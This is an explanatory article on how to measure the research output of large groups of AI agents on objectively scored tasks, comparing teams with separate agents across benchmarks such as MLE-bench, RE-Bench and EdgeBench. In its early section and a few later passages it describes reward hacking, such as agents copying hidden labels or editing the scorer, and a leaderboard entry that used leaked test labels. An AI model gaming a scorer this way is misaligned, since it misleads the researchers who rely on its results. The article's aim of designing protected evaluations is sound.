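# Measuring the research output of large groups of AI agents on objectively scored tasks

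## What these testbeds measure, and why role-play does not measure it

A multi-agent research testbed is an experimental set-up in which a group of AI agents works on a research problem and a computer program grades the group's work. An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) that runs in a loop with tools such as a terminal, so it can write code, run an experiment and change its approach if the results are poor. AI companies now put hundreds or thousands of agents on one problem at the same time, and the testbeds are meant to measure how much more research 10, 100 or 1,000 agents produce than one.

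The number of agents in a group is not enough to tell us how much research the group produces. A thousand agents that all try the same idea produce about as much as one, while a thousand that split up the possibilities and build on whatever works might produce much more. Research output is also hard to judge by observing a company at work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators from the nonprofit had a high level of access and tried to judge how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it. A testbed covers far less than a whole company, but an outsider with the same task and grading program can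 repeat the measurement.

### Ten agents and a hidden test set

Suppose a researcher has a model that sorts photographs into categories and gets 20% of them wrong. The researcher gives ten agents the same goal of reducing this error by changing the training code. Any group of agents with a common goal is a *collective*, whether or not its members communicate.

The researcher sets aside two batches of photographs for grading. Agents may test their attempts on the first batch as often as they like, and their error on it is the *development score*. They get no feedback from the second batch during the run, and their error on it is the *held-out score*. A program called the *scorer* computes both scores without human judgment.

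Two batches are necessary because ten agents can try hundreds of changes in an afternoon. If they keep every change that lowers the development error, some of those changes will help only on the development photographs. The development error might drop to 15% while the held-out error stays at 17%. This is *adaptive overfitting*, improvement that comes from repeated feedback on the same test and does not hold on new data. *Reward hacking* is a cruder failure, in which an agent gets the error to zero without doing any research, either by copying the correct labels from a file it finds or by editing the scorer.

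If the ten agents work separately, the researcher takes the best of their ten results, which the literature calls *best@10* or best-of-N. If they can see one another's work in progress through a *shared record*, which may be a forum, log, folder or code repository, they are a *team*, and their best result is *team@10*. In a *flat team*, all members are equals with no assigned roles. In an *orchestrated team*, one agent hands out the work and collects the reports.

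In a hypothetical example, a typical lone agent reduces held-out error from 20% to 18.4%, the best of ten separate agents reaches 17.0%, and a team of ten reaches 16.5%. The team beats the lone agent by 1.9 percentage points, but 1.4 of those points come from having ten tries instead of one. The remaining 0.5 points are the *coordination gain*, the amount by which team@k beats best@k when both have the same resources. If the team had reached only 17.3%, it would still have beaten the lone agent by 1.1 points, but its coordination gain would have been −0.3 points.

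Extra tries help because agents given the same problem do not all do the same thing. *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure* describes an experiment in which thirty agents each planned a reanalysis of the same published study of gene activity in a bacterium. They produced 18 different workflows, and 29 of the thirty plans departed from the published one. Some of that variety presumably comes from the mix of agents, ten from each of three companies, and the plans were not scored. Still, when approaches vary this much, the best of thirty results will usually beat the average one, even if the agents never communicate. If one agent in ten finds a particular approach, about 65% of groups of ten independent agents will include at least one that finds it.

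The simplest unit for checking that two setups used the same resources is the *agent-hour*. Ten agents that each run for six hours use 60 agent-hours, and so does one agent that runs for two and a half days. The unit is rough, because an hour counts the same whether an agent spends it generating text or waiting for a training job to finish. But it is enough to rule out the most common unfair comparison, between a large group and one agent that stopped after a single attempt.

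### What a role-play simulation records

Much work with groups of agents has no scorer of this kind. In a *role-play simulation*, agents act out people or jobs, and the outcome is their behaviour or a judge's opinion of it.

In a 2026 *Science Advances* study of agreement among up to 1,000 agents, Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues measured only the agents' behaviour. Öz (2026) describes the procedure in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw the current choices of all the others and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and no prompt told them to follow the majority. Most of the ten models tested still tended to choose the more popular option, and small initial differences could grow until the whole group agreed. The researchers described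 the strength of this tendency with one number for each model, the "majority force", which they used in the same equation that physicists use for atomic magnets lining up in iron.

The researchers measured whether a group reached consensus, how long that took, and how large a group could grow before consensus became extremely unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached consensus at 1,000, the largest size tested.

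These are sound measurements of conformity, but they have no bearing on how much research 1,000 agents can do. The result would have been the same if all 1,000 agents had settled on the other option. De Marzo told Öz that the work shows only that "a basic ingredient is in place" and does not show agents working together on complex tasks.

A simulation is easier to misjudge when it looks like research. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) is a set of standard tasks for comparing groups of agents. In one scenario, agents with complementary research profiles write a proposal together on a chosen topic, and a language model grades it against a rubric. Language models also grade the agents' communication and planning on five-point scales and check off milestones as the work proceeds. In the research scenario, a milestone can be answering five key questions about the proposal.

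Nobody runs the proposed experiment, so a plan that would fail in the laboratory can score as well as a good one if it reads as well. Checking the judge against human raters, as Zhu and colleagues did for their metrics, shows whether its scores resemble human ratings, but does not test whether the proposal would work.

The scores give some reason to doubt that the research task measures research ability. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 80.87 on it, and two Llama models with 70 billion scored 80.80 and 80.00. When the same three models had to find the causes of database faults, a task scored by fixed rules, they got 34, 53 and 28.5 respectively. Either model size makes no difference to writing a proposal, in which case a proposal is a poor gauge of research ability, or it does make a difference and the rubric missed it.

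In a more telling case, a building task in the video game Minecraft, one of the larger Llama models scored 75 for coordination and 0.21 for the task. The judge rated the agents' planning and communication highly, but they built almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues concluded that coordination does not make up for an inability to carry out the work. They could see this only because the Minecraft scenario had a rule-based score to compare with the judge's rating. In the research scenario, one judge's opinion can be compared only with another's, so the finding that a mesh of directly connected agents did best at research rests on the rubric alone.

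There is a further difficulty for anyone who wants to compare groups of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues compute progress on milestones as

$$\mathrm{KPI} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j$$

where *N* is the number of agents, *M* the number of milestones and *n<sub>j</sub>* the number of milestones to which agent *j* contributed. A lone agent that reaches every milestone scores 1. Ten agents that reach every milestone by dividing them up, one contributor to each, score 0.1. The formula describes how widely the members of one group shared in the work, which is a reasonable thing to want to know, but it would show a tenfold loss where the output had not changed at all.

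Simulations are the right tool for studying behaviour. De Marzo worries that individually well-behaved agents could reach a collectively harmful state through conformity alone, and an experiment with no right answer isolates the effect of conformity. Conformity also matters to research teams, because ten agents that drift towards the most popular approach on the shared record lose the variety that made ten attempts better than one. Simulations can reveal this risk, and ratings of communication may help explain why a team did badly, but only a scored task can measure how much the drift worsens results.

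### Real results with no yardstick

Having agents work on real data instead of role-playing solves part of the problem. Two demonstrations in autumn 2026 did this on a large scale.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the company's agents made a discovery in biology with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents searched for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) describes the process in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. The team supplied one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours, with no human input, the agents scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes and filed 19 reports for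 people to review. One report described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a long run of repeating DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted into a gene-editing tool.

Laboratory tests could have shown that the agents were wrong, but they supported the agents on one point. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. The scientists had not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and they did not know what the system does.

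The search provides very little evidence of what a large group adds, though. The run took 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Agents opened tasks along the way, so the 949 sessions may not all have run at once, and multiplying 949 by 21.5 hours could greatly overstate the agent-hours. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues attribute the find to Claude's direct examination of the DNA. Constantin says an agent on a side path noticed the repeats "by eye". The way the search was organised may have led an agent to that stretch of DNA, or an agent may have found it because enough agents looked in enough places. A second run with the same number of tokens and no communication would help to distinguish these explanations, but neither the abstract by Yoon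 and colleagues nor Constantin's account includes one.

The search also led to a dispute about what the agents started with. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, an expert at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. An open-ended discovery is open to this kind of dispute because nobody fixed beforehand what the agents could know or how much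 help they would get.

OpenAI's demonstration, described in *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, included a comparison. OpenAI and its partners, PerturbAI and Scripps Research, presented leads that might be relevant to diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. The agents worked from an atlas of what happens in mouse brains when researchers disrupt genes linked to disease, and connected those results with the scientific literature. EconoTimes reported 1,946 agents in *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing*. One lead connected disrupting the gene *Dctn1* with cholesterol production, and the researchers said it needs to be tested in experiments.

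Experts compared 20 matched pairs of reports without knowing which came from the many agents and which from a single-agent set-up. In 60 judgments, they preferred the many-agent report 45 times and the single-agent report 10 times, with five ties. The preference is clear, even though the judgments are not independent because they cover only 20 pairs. But as EconoTimes points out, it does not establish that the biological explanations were accurate. In the largest workload, the many agents cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11, a difference that may have remained visible even with the systems' names hidden.

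The budgets are a second weakness. If all 1,946 agents ran for the full 32 minutes, they used a little over 1,000 agent-hours, which would take a single agent about 43 days. EconoTimes does not report that the single agent was given that much time, nor does it report a comparison group of separate agents whose best report could serve as best@k. The claimed time saving has even weaker support, because the researchers based their estimate that a person would need months to a year on assumed reading times and did not time anyone.

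### What a testbed needs

Both demonstrations may turn out to be good biology, but they only partly met the four requirements for measuring a group's output: a checkable task, a fixed budget, a comparison group and a protected score.

A task is checkable when running code, a hidden test set or a proof checker can determine how good a solution is, so that even a well-written solution can turn out to be worthless. A good deal of real science is not checkable in this sense. For example, an *automated-scientist pipeline*, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes a paper on a research question with little human input, produces a paper without an objective score.

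Experimenters have to set the budget before the run and count everything the group consumes, including the tokens agents use to read one another's messages. Otherwise a larger group also gets more resources, and the experiment measures the effect of those extra resources.

*An atlas of transcription factor cooperation*, a 2026 study of the proteins that switch genes on and off, tested its orchestrated system against a single agent on 50 findings, ten from each of five classes. The single agent got the same task file, opening prompt and data files as the full system. The task file left out the categories of answer so that neither side could work out the expected one from the prompt. The two sides still used different amounts of compute, because the single agent ran once per finding with no orchestration loop. One agent also cannot stand in for many separate ones, so isolating the gain from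 cooperation requires a comparison group with as many agents as the team and the shared record switched off.

A protected score is one that the agents can neither see during the run nor alter. In the photograph example, the researcher keeps the second batch on a machine the agents cannot reach. After all the agents have stopped, the researcher grades the team and the ten separate agents on that batch once.

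## Choosing the research task and its score

The choice of task determines whether an experiment can detect a coordination gain. In the photograph example, the team's error was 0.5 points lower than that of the best of ten separate agents. Suppose instead that the task is much easier, and that one test photograph in a hundred has a wrong label, so no honest method can get far below 1% error. The best separate agent might reach 1.10% and the team 1.05%, a difference of only five photographs in a test set of 10,000.

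### Six requirements

A usable task needs a continuous score, one that improves a little when the work gets a little better. If the researcher recorded only whether the error was below 18%, the team at 16.5% and the best separate agent at 17.0% would both pass and appear tied.

The task also needs room for improvement above best@k, the best score among k separate agents, where k is the size of the largest group in the study. The usual check is for room above the best single agent, but this is too weak because ten separate agents get ten tries. If each agent solves a problem half the time, the chance that at least one of ten solves it is 99.9%, so a team has almost no room to improve on that.

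The final score must come from a hidden test, since agents tend to overfit any score they can see. A human reference is less essential, but without one it is hard to know whether an improvement of 0.5 points would take an expert a morning or a year.

The compute a task requires matters more for groups than for single agents. Comparing a team of ten with ten separate agents takes 20 agents. If each agent uses its own GPU (the kind of chip used to train models) for 24 hours, running the comparison three times on a single task takes 1,440 GPU-hours.

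Finally, the work has to produce intermediate results that other agents can build on, such as a working program, a cleaned data set or a proved lemma. If the solution is one lucky guess, agents have nothing useful to add to a shared record until the task is solved.

Even a task that meets all six requirements can show only that the winning team is better at that task, not that it is better at science. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) surveys benchmarks for automated research and sorts them by what a good score would establish. Its five levels, from lowest to highest, are surface plausibility, correctness on a specified task, competence backed by evidence about the process, performance calibrated against people, and a real scientific contribution. Most of the works it classifies are at the second level, and it describes the fifth as a direction for future benchmarks.

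### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a data set. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. An agent gets the description and the data, trains models, and submits a file of predictions. A program grades the file on hidden data and compares the result with the original competitors' scores. During the run, the agent can check its file's format but gets no score, so it has to set aside some of the training data and compute its own development score.

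The main score is the share of attempts that would have won a bronze, silver or gold medal. In 2024 the best set-up, OpenAI's o1-preview model with a search program called AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight. Extra attempts alone doubled the score, so a team of eight agents would have had to beat 34.1% to show any gain from coordination.

Scores have risen a long way since then. In April 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* had medals in 77.8% of competitions, but its developers acknowledged that it used leaked test labels. The best entries not flagged for this had 61.3%. In August, Huawei's *ScienceFlow* (2026) reached 70.2% within 24 hours, against 65.3% for its strongest rival. Huawei allowed it up to two GPUs per task, twice the benchmark's default, and estimated that it would have scored 63.6% with one. Running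 conditions differ often enough that *Praxist* (2026), which presents another system, declines to compare its results with the public leaderboard.

The leaderboard also can't be used to measure the effect of cooperation. ScienceFlow can run several workers that exchange progress summaries, but its entry has no matching group of workers that didn't communicate.

One pass through all 75 competitions takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so many researchers use MLE-bench Lite, the 22 simplest. These are competitions for which Chan and colleagues thought an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. Six of the entries that the ScienceFlow team compares have exactly the same score on Lite:

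| System | Language model | Lite (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) | All 75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
| PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 58.8 | 40.0 | 61.3 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 64.0 | 42.2 | 64.4 |
| Iris | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 44.4 | 64.9 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3 | 64.0 | 46.7 | 65.3 |
| *ScienceFlow* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.3 | 74.6 | 44.4 | 70.2 |

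A score of 80.3% is 53 medals in 66 attempts, three at each competition. The six systems are up to 17 points apart on the 38 competitions of medium difficulty, but they would seem equally good if tested only on Lite. A gain from cooperation could go undetected on Lite in the same way.

Single models are close to the same level. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 12 hours per competition on Lite. GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% of the competitions, and GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each won medals in 72.7%. The difference is one competition out of 22, and it depends on the software around the model. With general-purpose coding tools instead, GLM-5.3 scored 77.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 72.7%.

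A nearly solved benchmark can still be used to measure efficiency and reliability. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Siegel and Narayanan, 2026) did this with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific code, after accuracy had levelled off. For a team of agents, the equivalent measure is the time it takes to reach a fixed score. In a ScienceFlow test on one Lite competition, switching off the system's mechanism for returning to earlier saved work raised the median time to a first medal from 2.1 hours to 5.2. Lite could therefore show whether teams reach a known standard faster, though it is poorly suited to detecting better final results.

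### Old competitions and known answers

Many Kaggle competitors publish their winning methods, and language models train on much of the public internet. A model may therefore do well because its training data included the solution, or even the test data, a problem called *contamination*. Early in their work, Chan and colleagues found that the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of a well-known Kaggle data set of Titanic passengers.

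Chan and colleagues tested in two ways whether familiarity with the competitions affected scores. First, they measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's page and most popular discussion posts, using the average probability the model assigned to the text. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. Second, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate went from 8.5% to 8.4%. Both results are reassuring about GPT-4o, but it won few medals to begin with, and Chan and colleagues offered no guarantee about later models.

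Contamination can distort a comparison between a team and separate agents in either direction. If every agent remembers the winning method, both groups start near the top and have little left to gain. If only one agent in ten remembers it, that agent can post it to the team's shared record, and all ten can then spend their time refining it. The team may well beat best@10, but part of its gain would come from sharing a remembered method. Running both groups on disguised descriptions as well as the originals would give some idea of how much this matters.

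Some competitions have plainer faults. OpenAI lists one about requests for free pizza in which a username field reveals the outcome, and three others in which files available to the agent leak test labels or make a perfect or near-perfect score trivial to get. In three more, the top and median human scores are almost the same. Lite includes the pizza competition, these last three, and another with a data-preparation error, so known problems affect five of its 22 tasks. OpenAI has postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark because fixing the tasks now would invalidate the results already on the leaderboard.

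### What medals leave out

Medals reduce a continuous score to a few levels, and the thresholds vary with the number of teams in the competition. An entry in the top 40% earns at least a bronze if there are fewer than 250 teams, but a bronze requires a place in the top 10% if there are 1,000 or more.

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one competition can distort a medal count. The study ran an agent on 17 Lite competitions under six search policies, three times under each policy, for a total of 306 final submissions. These won 31 gold medals, 17 of them in one competition, on detecting insults in online comments. It had only 50 human entrants, so fifth place was enough for gold. Twelve competitions produced no gold, and nine of those produced no medals at all.

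Two other papers suggest that a group of agents could earn a gold medal in the insults competition without doing any research. The competition's metric is AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives the gold threshold as 0.833. In the experiments of *Diversity over Scale* (2026), all agents start from a shared program, which for this competition was a first attempt by a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. That program scores 0.881, which is already above the gold threshold.

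At the other extreme, 150 human teams have a perfect AUC of 1 in a competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs. Ko and colleagues point out that a submission scoring 0.99996 gets no medal.

Ranking methods by gold medals can even favor the one that is usually worse. The plain agent won gold in 11.8% of its runs, twice the rate of a version that combined ideas from four candidate programs into a new program. But the combining version produced a valid submission in 96% of runs, compared with 78% for the plain agent, and on average it beat 47% of the human leaderboard, compared with 37%.

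Ko and colleagues therefore rank by percentile, the share of human entries that a submission beats. The weakness of this measure is that a small gain in score can change the percentile a lot when human scores are close together. In a competition on converting written English to its spoken form, for example, raising accuracy from 0.964 to 0.990 moves a submission from the 6th percentile to the 47th.

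*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* also provides the figures for a simpler scale, which places a score *s* between the score for doing nothing, *s*<sub>0</sub>, and a perfect score, *s*<sup>*</sup>:

$$C = \frac{s - s_0}{s^* - s_0}$$

In *Tabular Playground Series May 2022*, one of the crowded competitions, the gold threshold is 0.9965, so a team already at gold can gain at most 0.0035. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, the gold threshold is 0.10, but no method can get near a perfect score because people's preferences are partly unpredictable. The room for improvement is therefore the distance to the best attainable result, which is often unknown and has to be estimated from a pilot study.

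Medals can sometimes separate agents better than a continuous score. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored the released MLE-bench runs of 27 agents on 74 competitions. Medals sorted the top ten agents into four statistically distinct groups, while a continuous score found only three, because Kaggle metrics produce a few extreme values that make the average noisier. Medals are a reasonable way to rank very different agents over the whole benchmark, but raw scores are safer for a study of cooperation, which usually has fewer tasks and looks for a smaller difference.

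### Research engineering and new methods

RE-Bench has the best human baseline of any task set here. Zhang and colleagues report that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at its seven research-engineering environments. *K-Bench* (2026) recounts that when RE-Bench appeared in 2024, agents beat the experts with a two-hour budget but fell behind with an eight-hour budget, because people made better use of the extra time.

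Zhang and colleagues note that the human figure for 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, and that nobody worked for the full 32 hours. This human best@4 is a fair standard for four separate agents but a low one for a team of four, since four experts who talked to each other might have done better.

Agents have also become much stronger since 2024. Many of the in-house tests at AI companies, which are the nearest equivalents to METR's, are no longer informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research were saturated, meaning they no longer distinguished stronger models from weaker ones for the company's purposes. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

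Yet the underlying scores were still rising. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of a later Anthropic system card, lists the average speedups that three successive models achieved on a task of speeding up language-model training: 17 times for Claude Opus 4.5, 34 for Opus 4.6 and 52 for Mythos Preview. All the tasks in the suite count as saturated because Mythos Preview beat the top human performance on each. A task like this may still be usable for a study of teams if the researcher uses the speedup as the score and ignores the human threshold.

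In research-method tasks, the agent has to find a better method rather than engineer a better system. MLRC-Bench draws on seven machine-learning research competitions. The agent changes the code in a protected repository and picks the version with the best development score, which is then scored on held-out data. Scores measure improvement relative to a baseline and a human solution, and are negative if the agent does worse than the baseline. FML-bench, AIRS-Bench and MLS-Bench are also sets of machine-learning research tasks. MLS-Bench has 140 tasks.

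MLRC-Bench also gives a reason not to judge research by how it looks. Ratings of how novel the agents' methods were had a correlation of −0.06 with how well the methods worked. The ratings may still measure novelty well, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but they can't replace running the code.

*Scientist World* (2026) extends the idea to 1,000 research environments. Running every model on all of them was too expensive, so the study used a fixed set of ten that need less computing power. It scored improving an existing method separately from inventing one from scratch, and some models ranked much higher on one than on the other. The same could easily be true of teams. Sharing code probably helps more when there is existing code to improve, so a study that uses only improvement tasks may overstate how much cooperation helps invention.

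### Long optimisation tasks

In an optimisation task, agents look for the fastest program, the shortest route or the tightest schedule. Usually nobody knows the best possible answer, which makes these tasks attractive for large groups. In KernelBench, for example, agents write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chip, and the grader checks that each kernel's output is correct and measures its speed.

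Dong and colleagues tested what happens when a continuous score is converted to pass or fail, using the results of 145 models on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests with human contestants to compare against. The top ten models fall into three distinct groups by contest score. If passing means matching the median human, five models pass 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten become indistinguishable. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separates the newest models again, but 89% of the models released before 2026 fail every problem. A pass mark at any level therefore gives information only about agents that perform close to it.

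A second experiment by Dong and colleagues gives an even plainer example. In a task to speed up a portfolio calculation, three leading models passed every run, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two.

For quantities such as running time, they recommend the score

$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

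where *J* is the agent's result, *J*<sub>base</sub> a baseline and *J*<sub>ref</sub> a strong human or expert result. Suppose the baseline program takes 80 seconds and the expert's takes 40. A program that takes 40 seconds scores 1, one that takes 20 scores 2, and one that takes 10 scores 3. Each halving of the time counts equally. An incorrect program scores 0 however fast it is.

The upper limit of 3 prevents one extreme result from dominating the average over many tasks, but it can also hide a gain. A team that gets the time down to 5 seconds scores the same as separate agents that reach 10. Dong and colleagues advise replacing the reference with a stronger one if this happens often.

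The broadest set of long tasks is *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed group. It has 134 tasks, 51 of them public, in science and machine learning, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts would need an estimated 57 hours per task on average, and agents work for at least 12 hours. After 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.3 out of 100, GPT-5.5 scored 48.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 31.0. On the optimisation tasks, even Opus 4.8 scored only 36.5, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

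A study of teams would need to change the grading, because agents can submit repeatedly and learn from the results. They work in one container and submit to a judge in another, which runs hidden cases and returns scores or diagnostics. In one run, on reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, the agent submitted 224 times. When agents get this much feedback, the score is a development score, even if the cases are secret. A thousand agents could submit many thousands of times, so the final comparison needs further cases that the judge never used.

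### How long a run should last

The ByteDance team recorded scores throughout each run, which makes it possible to see how progress slows down. Averaged over all 134 tasks, the best score so far follows the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time since the start, *S*<sub>max</sub> is the level at which the curve flattens out, and *t*<sub>mid</sub> is the time at which the agent reaches half of *S*<sub>max</sub>. The exponent *β* controls how abrupt progress is. Reaching 90% of the final level takes 9<sup>1/*β*</sup> times as long as reaching 50%, which is nine times if *β* is 1 and 81 times if *β* is 0.5.

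The ByteDance team derives the curve from a simple model of research. A task consists of many small pieces, and each piece an agent has solved helps to unlock its neighbours. If *x* is the fraction solved, progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because there is little left to find. Growth is therefore proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). The model also assumes that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed, so that what counts is the logarithm of time:

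$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta x(1-x)$$

Solving this equation gives the curve above.

The curve fits very closely, with an *R*² of at least 0.997 for each of five models over 12 hours, and at least 0.993 in smaller experiments that ran for 28 and 72 hours. The explanation for the curve is less certain, because three other S-shaped curves based on different mathematics fit almost as well, with average errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for this one. Some curve of this general shape was likely to fit, since a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out almost all other variation.

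The shape of the score curve is enough for planning an experiment. Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight, so the first doubling of time added 6.7 points and the second added 4.1. A two-hour run reaches about three-quarters of the 12-hour score, which makes short runs tempting when every run needs 20 agents.

But short runs favour fast starters. GLM-5.1 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 2.7 points after two hours and by 6.4 after 12. Teams may well start slowly, since their members have to read one another's work before they can benefit from it, so a two-hour experiment could miss a gain that appears at hour six. A sensible approach is to record both groups' scores at regular intervals and run a pilot until both curves have begun to flatten. Fits to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour curves to within one point, so the pilot can sometimes stop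 early.

That works only for averages over many tasks, because progress on a single task comes in jumps. In the gravitational-wave run, the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of the 224 submissions raised it by 0.1 points or more. A study with one or two tasks could stop just before a jump, and the researchers would have no good way to tell.

The ByteDance team also tested whether agents on these tasks build on earlier work. On 17 tasks, it compared one 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six two-hour runs that each started from scratch. The long run scored 43.0 and the best short run scored 36.1. The six short runs together used the same 12 agent-hours as the long run, so the difference comes from accumulated work rather than extra tries.

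This is a single agent building on its own results, and other agents' results may be harder to use. Still, it gives a study of teams a target. Six agents working in parallel for two hours also use 12 agent-hours. They should score about 36.1 if they can't communicate, and they might get close to 43.0 if sharing a record were as good as each agent having done all the work itself. On a task where one long run is no better than several short ones, a shared record would probably help little.

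Any room a task leaves for improvement will run out as models get better. The ByteDance team measured how many points each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts. The gain for leading models had doubled roughly every three months since September 2025, so a pilot study from last year is a poor guide to how much room a task leaves for this year's agents.

### Training a small language model

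Autoresearch, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is much cheaper to run. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model from Karpathy's nanochat project, trains the model for a short fixed time, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries again. Many agents can run this loop at once, and each successful edit is a small, tested result that another agent can copy.

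The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

The loss is the usual one for training language models, the negative log of the probability the model gave each token, summed over the text. Lower is better. If a model has an average loss of 2.77 nats per token and a token covers four bytes on average, it scores 2.77 / (0.693 × 4), or about 1 bit per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair when an agent changes how the model splits text into tokens. Otherwise the score could improve or worsen just because the tokens got longer or shorter.

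Agents see this score after every experiment, so it is a development score, and the final comparison needs a separate batch of text. The task has no human leaderboard, only the hand-written code the agents start from. Nobody knows how low the score could go within the fixed training time.

### Matching the task to the group

Long optimisation tasks and small-model training are the best candidates for testing whether cooperation produces better results. Their scores are continuous, each improvement can be the starting point for the next, and measurement doesn't stop at a medal threshold. Both need an extra hidden test. The medium-difficulty competitions in MLE-bench are a good complement for anyone who can afford them, because they come with a hidden test and human scores. The entries for room below describe single agents or existing systems, so a pilot with k separate agents is still necessary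 before any comparison with a team of k.

| Tasks | Continuous score | Room left in 2026 | Hidden test | Human reference | Cost | Results to build on | Suitable for collectives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, all 75 | Yes, if raw scores replace medals | Some, mainly outside Lite | Yes, with known leaks | Kaggle leaderboards | 1,800 GPU-hours per pass | Code, features, trained models | Yes, but expensive |
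| MLE-bench Lite | Yes, if raw scores replace medals | Little | Yes, but five of 22 tasks have known faults | Kaggle leaderboards | 528 GPU-hours per pass | Code, features, trained models | For pilots and for measuring speed |
| RE-Bench | Yes | Needs a new pilot | Check each environment | 71 expert attempts | 56 agent-hours per pass | Code | Where comparison with people matters most |
| MLRC-Bench | Yes | Needs a pilot | Yes | Human competition solutions | Seven tasks | Code and methods | Yes, for work on new methods |
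| *EdgeBench* | Yes | Large: best model at 51 of 100 | Must be added, since the judge gives feedback | Estimated expert hours, no expert scores | 12 agent-hours or more per task | Programs, partial proofs, analyses | Yes, especially for long runs |
| ALE-Bench | Yes | Good, if scores above the median human count | Keep some cases back | Contest results | Low, with no models to train | Programs and search strategies | Yes |
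| KernelBench | Yes, speed | Needs a pilot | Keep some inputs back | Reference code | Low | Faster code | Yes |
| Autoresearch on nanochat | Yes, bits per byte | Unknown | Must be added | Hand-written starting code | Low, with short training runs | Tested code changes | Yes, including large groups |

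## Setting up the agents and what they share

The only difference between the team and the separate agents should be the shared record, and most of the work of setting up an experiment is making sure nothing else differs by accident.

### The apparatus

Each agent needs its own *sandbox*, a computing environment where it can edit files and run programs without affecting anything outside. It also needs its own *context*, the text a language model takes as input when it chooses its next step. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a sandbox each and had them work on an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one.

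Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' data and ran the scorer on a remote server outside the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to the server to get a score. The agents also had a forum for their findings and a store for their code.

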